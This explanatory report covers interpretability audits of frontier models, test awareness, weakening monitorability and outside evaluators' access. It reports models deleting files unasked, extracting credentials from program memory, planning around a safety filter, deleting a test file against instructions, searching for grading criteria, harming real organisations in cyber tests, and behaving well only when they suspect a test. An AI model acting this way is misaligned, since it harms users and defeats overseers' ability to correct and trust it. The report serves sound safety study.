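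Much of the other white-box work started from misbehaviour people had already noticed. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in Anthropic's own coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut the transcripts off just before the destructive step and repeatedly had the model continue from there. When they steered it towards calm or relaxation, it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

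In sessions without steering, the researchers then found that directions for positive emotions were more active just before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think. The internal measurement and the behavioural check agree, which makes this one of the better-supported explanations in the system cards. But it explains a behaviour that was already known, and doesn't show that the researchers would have found it by looking at emotions.

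In another case, a feature's label was misleading. The model had no credentials to sign some code, so it tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while it did so. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model refuse to continue, not act more recklessly as the label might suggest. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model went back to ordinary methods. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness.

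The tools also gave different impressions of the model's intentions. After a safety filter rejected a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned a way around the filter. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a variant of the activation oracle, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, though the verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic concludes that the model represented getting around a check, but does not conclude that it thought doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers had no independent record of the model's intentions to check it against.

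In a third episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader had influenced the deletion.

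Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, indicate that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. Such a finding would help an auditor tell recklessness from ignorance, which can produce the same action.

### Why there is no detection rate

An audit of a new model cannot measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because it lacks the known faulty models and matched benign models needed to calculate them. Auditors can compare the new model with an earlier version, but that version is not a benign control. The early version of Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved slightly more than the final one.

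This makes a clean result hard to interpret. When Anthropic compared the two versions of Sonnet 4.5, it found no deception or secrecy features among those that had changed. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the method detects 90% of deceptive models, but only to about 8% if it detects 20%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the true one for a frontier model, and Anthropic says its search can't rule out deception.

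A threshold based on ordinary data can still flag many ordinary transcripts when many features are monitored. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic monitored features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation would rank in the top 1% of a calibration set. If there were 20 such features and they varied independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Anthropic therefore grouped the flagged transcripts, discarded uninteresting groups and had people read the most worrying ones. These readers found real problems, including a case in which the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to score its work. But they didn't know how many problems the features had missed.

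When a company rates a model's risk, the model's behaviour can still matter more than any finding about its internals. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran the sandbagging game, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

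Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if a model can suspect that it is being tested. That suspicion could control a dormant mechanism, as the input t did in toy model C. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will behave well in every test it suspects, however unusual the scenario, just as a model that always behaves well would. Running more tests that the model suspects will therefore not tell the two apart.

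Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it detected none of 500 tests, it would almost certainly fail at least one. If it detected 96% of them, only 20 could expose it, and it would have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing them all.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently, so the 96% is not the share of tests that are worthless. To measure how much the suspicion affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and observe what the model does, as in the suppression experiments.

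A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less complete guide to what it has noticed. UK AISI found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take them about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

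Interpretability tools can detect some cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was about 0.3%, or seven of roughly 2,700 turns. However, the audits also involved higher stakes than the coding sessions, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real use might produce more false signs of awareness. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer used to find these signs.

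Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed the choices, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

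Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. They were following up on UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, in which the model had internet access and its usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model can therefore behave worse, as well as better, when it believes it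 is being tested.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated caused this. The two explanations predict the same results in tests that the models recognise as tests, but different behaviour elsewhere.

### What outside evaluators can examine

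Apollo Research tests models for attempts to subvert human control. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need more than the finished model, partly because models may be aware that they are being tested. An evaluator with access to versions saved during training could make the kind of comparison that Anthropic made for Sonnet 4.5, provided the evaluator could read those versions' activations as well as their answers.

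Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work with company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic keeps the right to require some redactions.

The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, but similar redactions in an audit of a model's internals would leave readers unable to check its conclusion.

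In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. METR can sample text from versions saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which allows only a black-box comparison between versions. Apollo Research receives selected training versions and relevant training data.

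NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as far more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The fourth assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, also distinguishes the programme from employee-level access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning text and many transcripts from earlier tests. They can also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about it.
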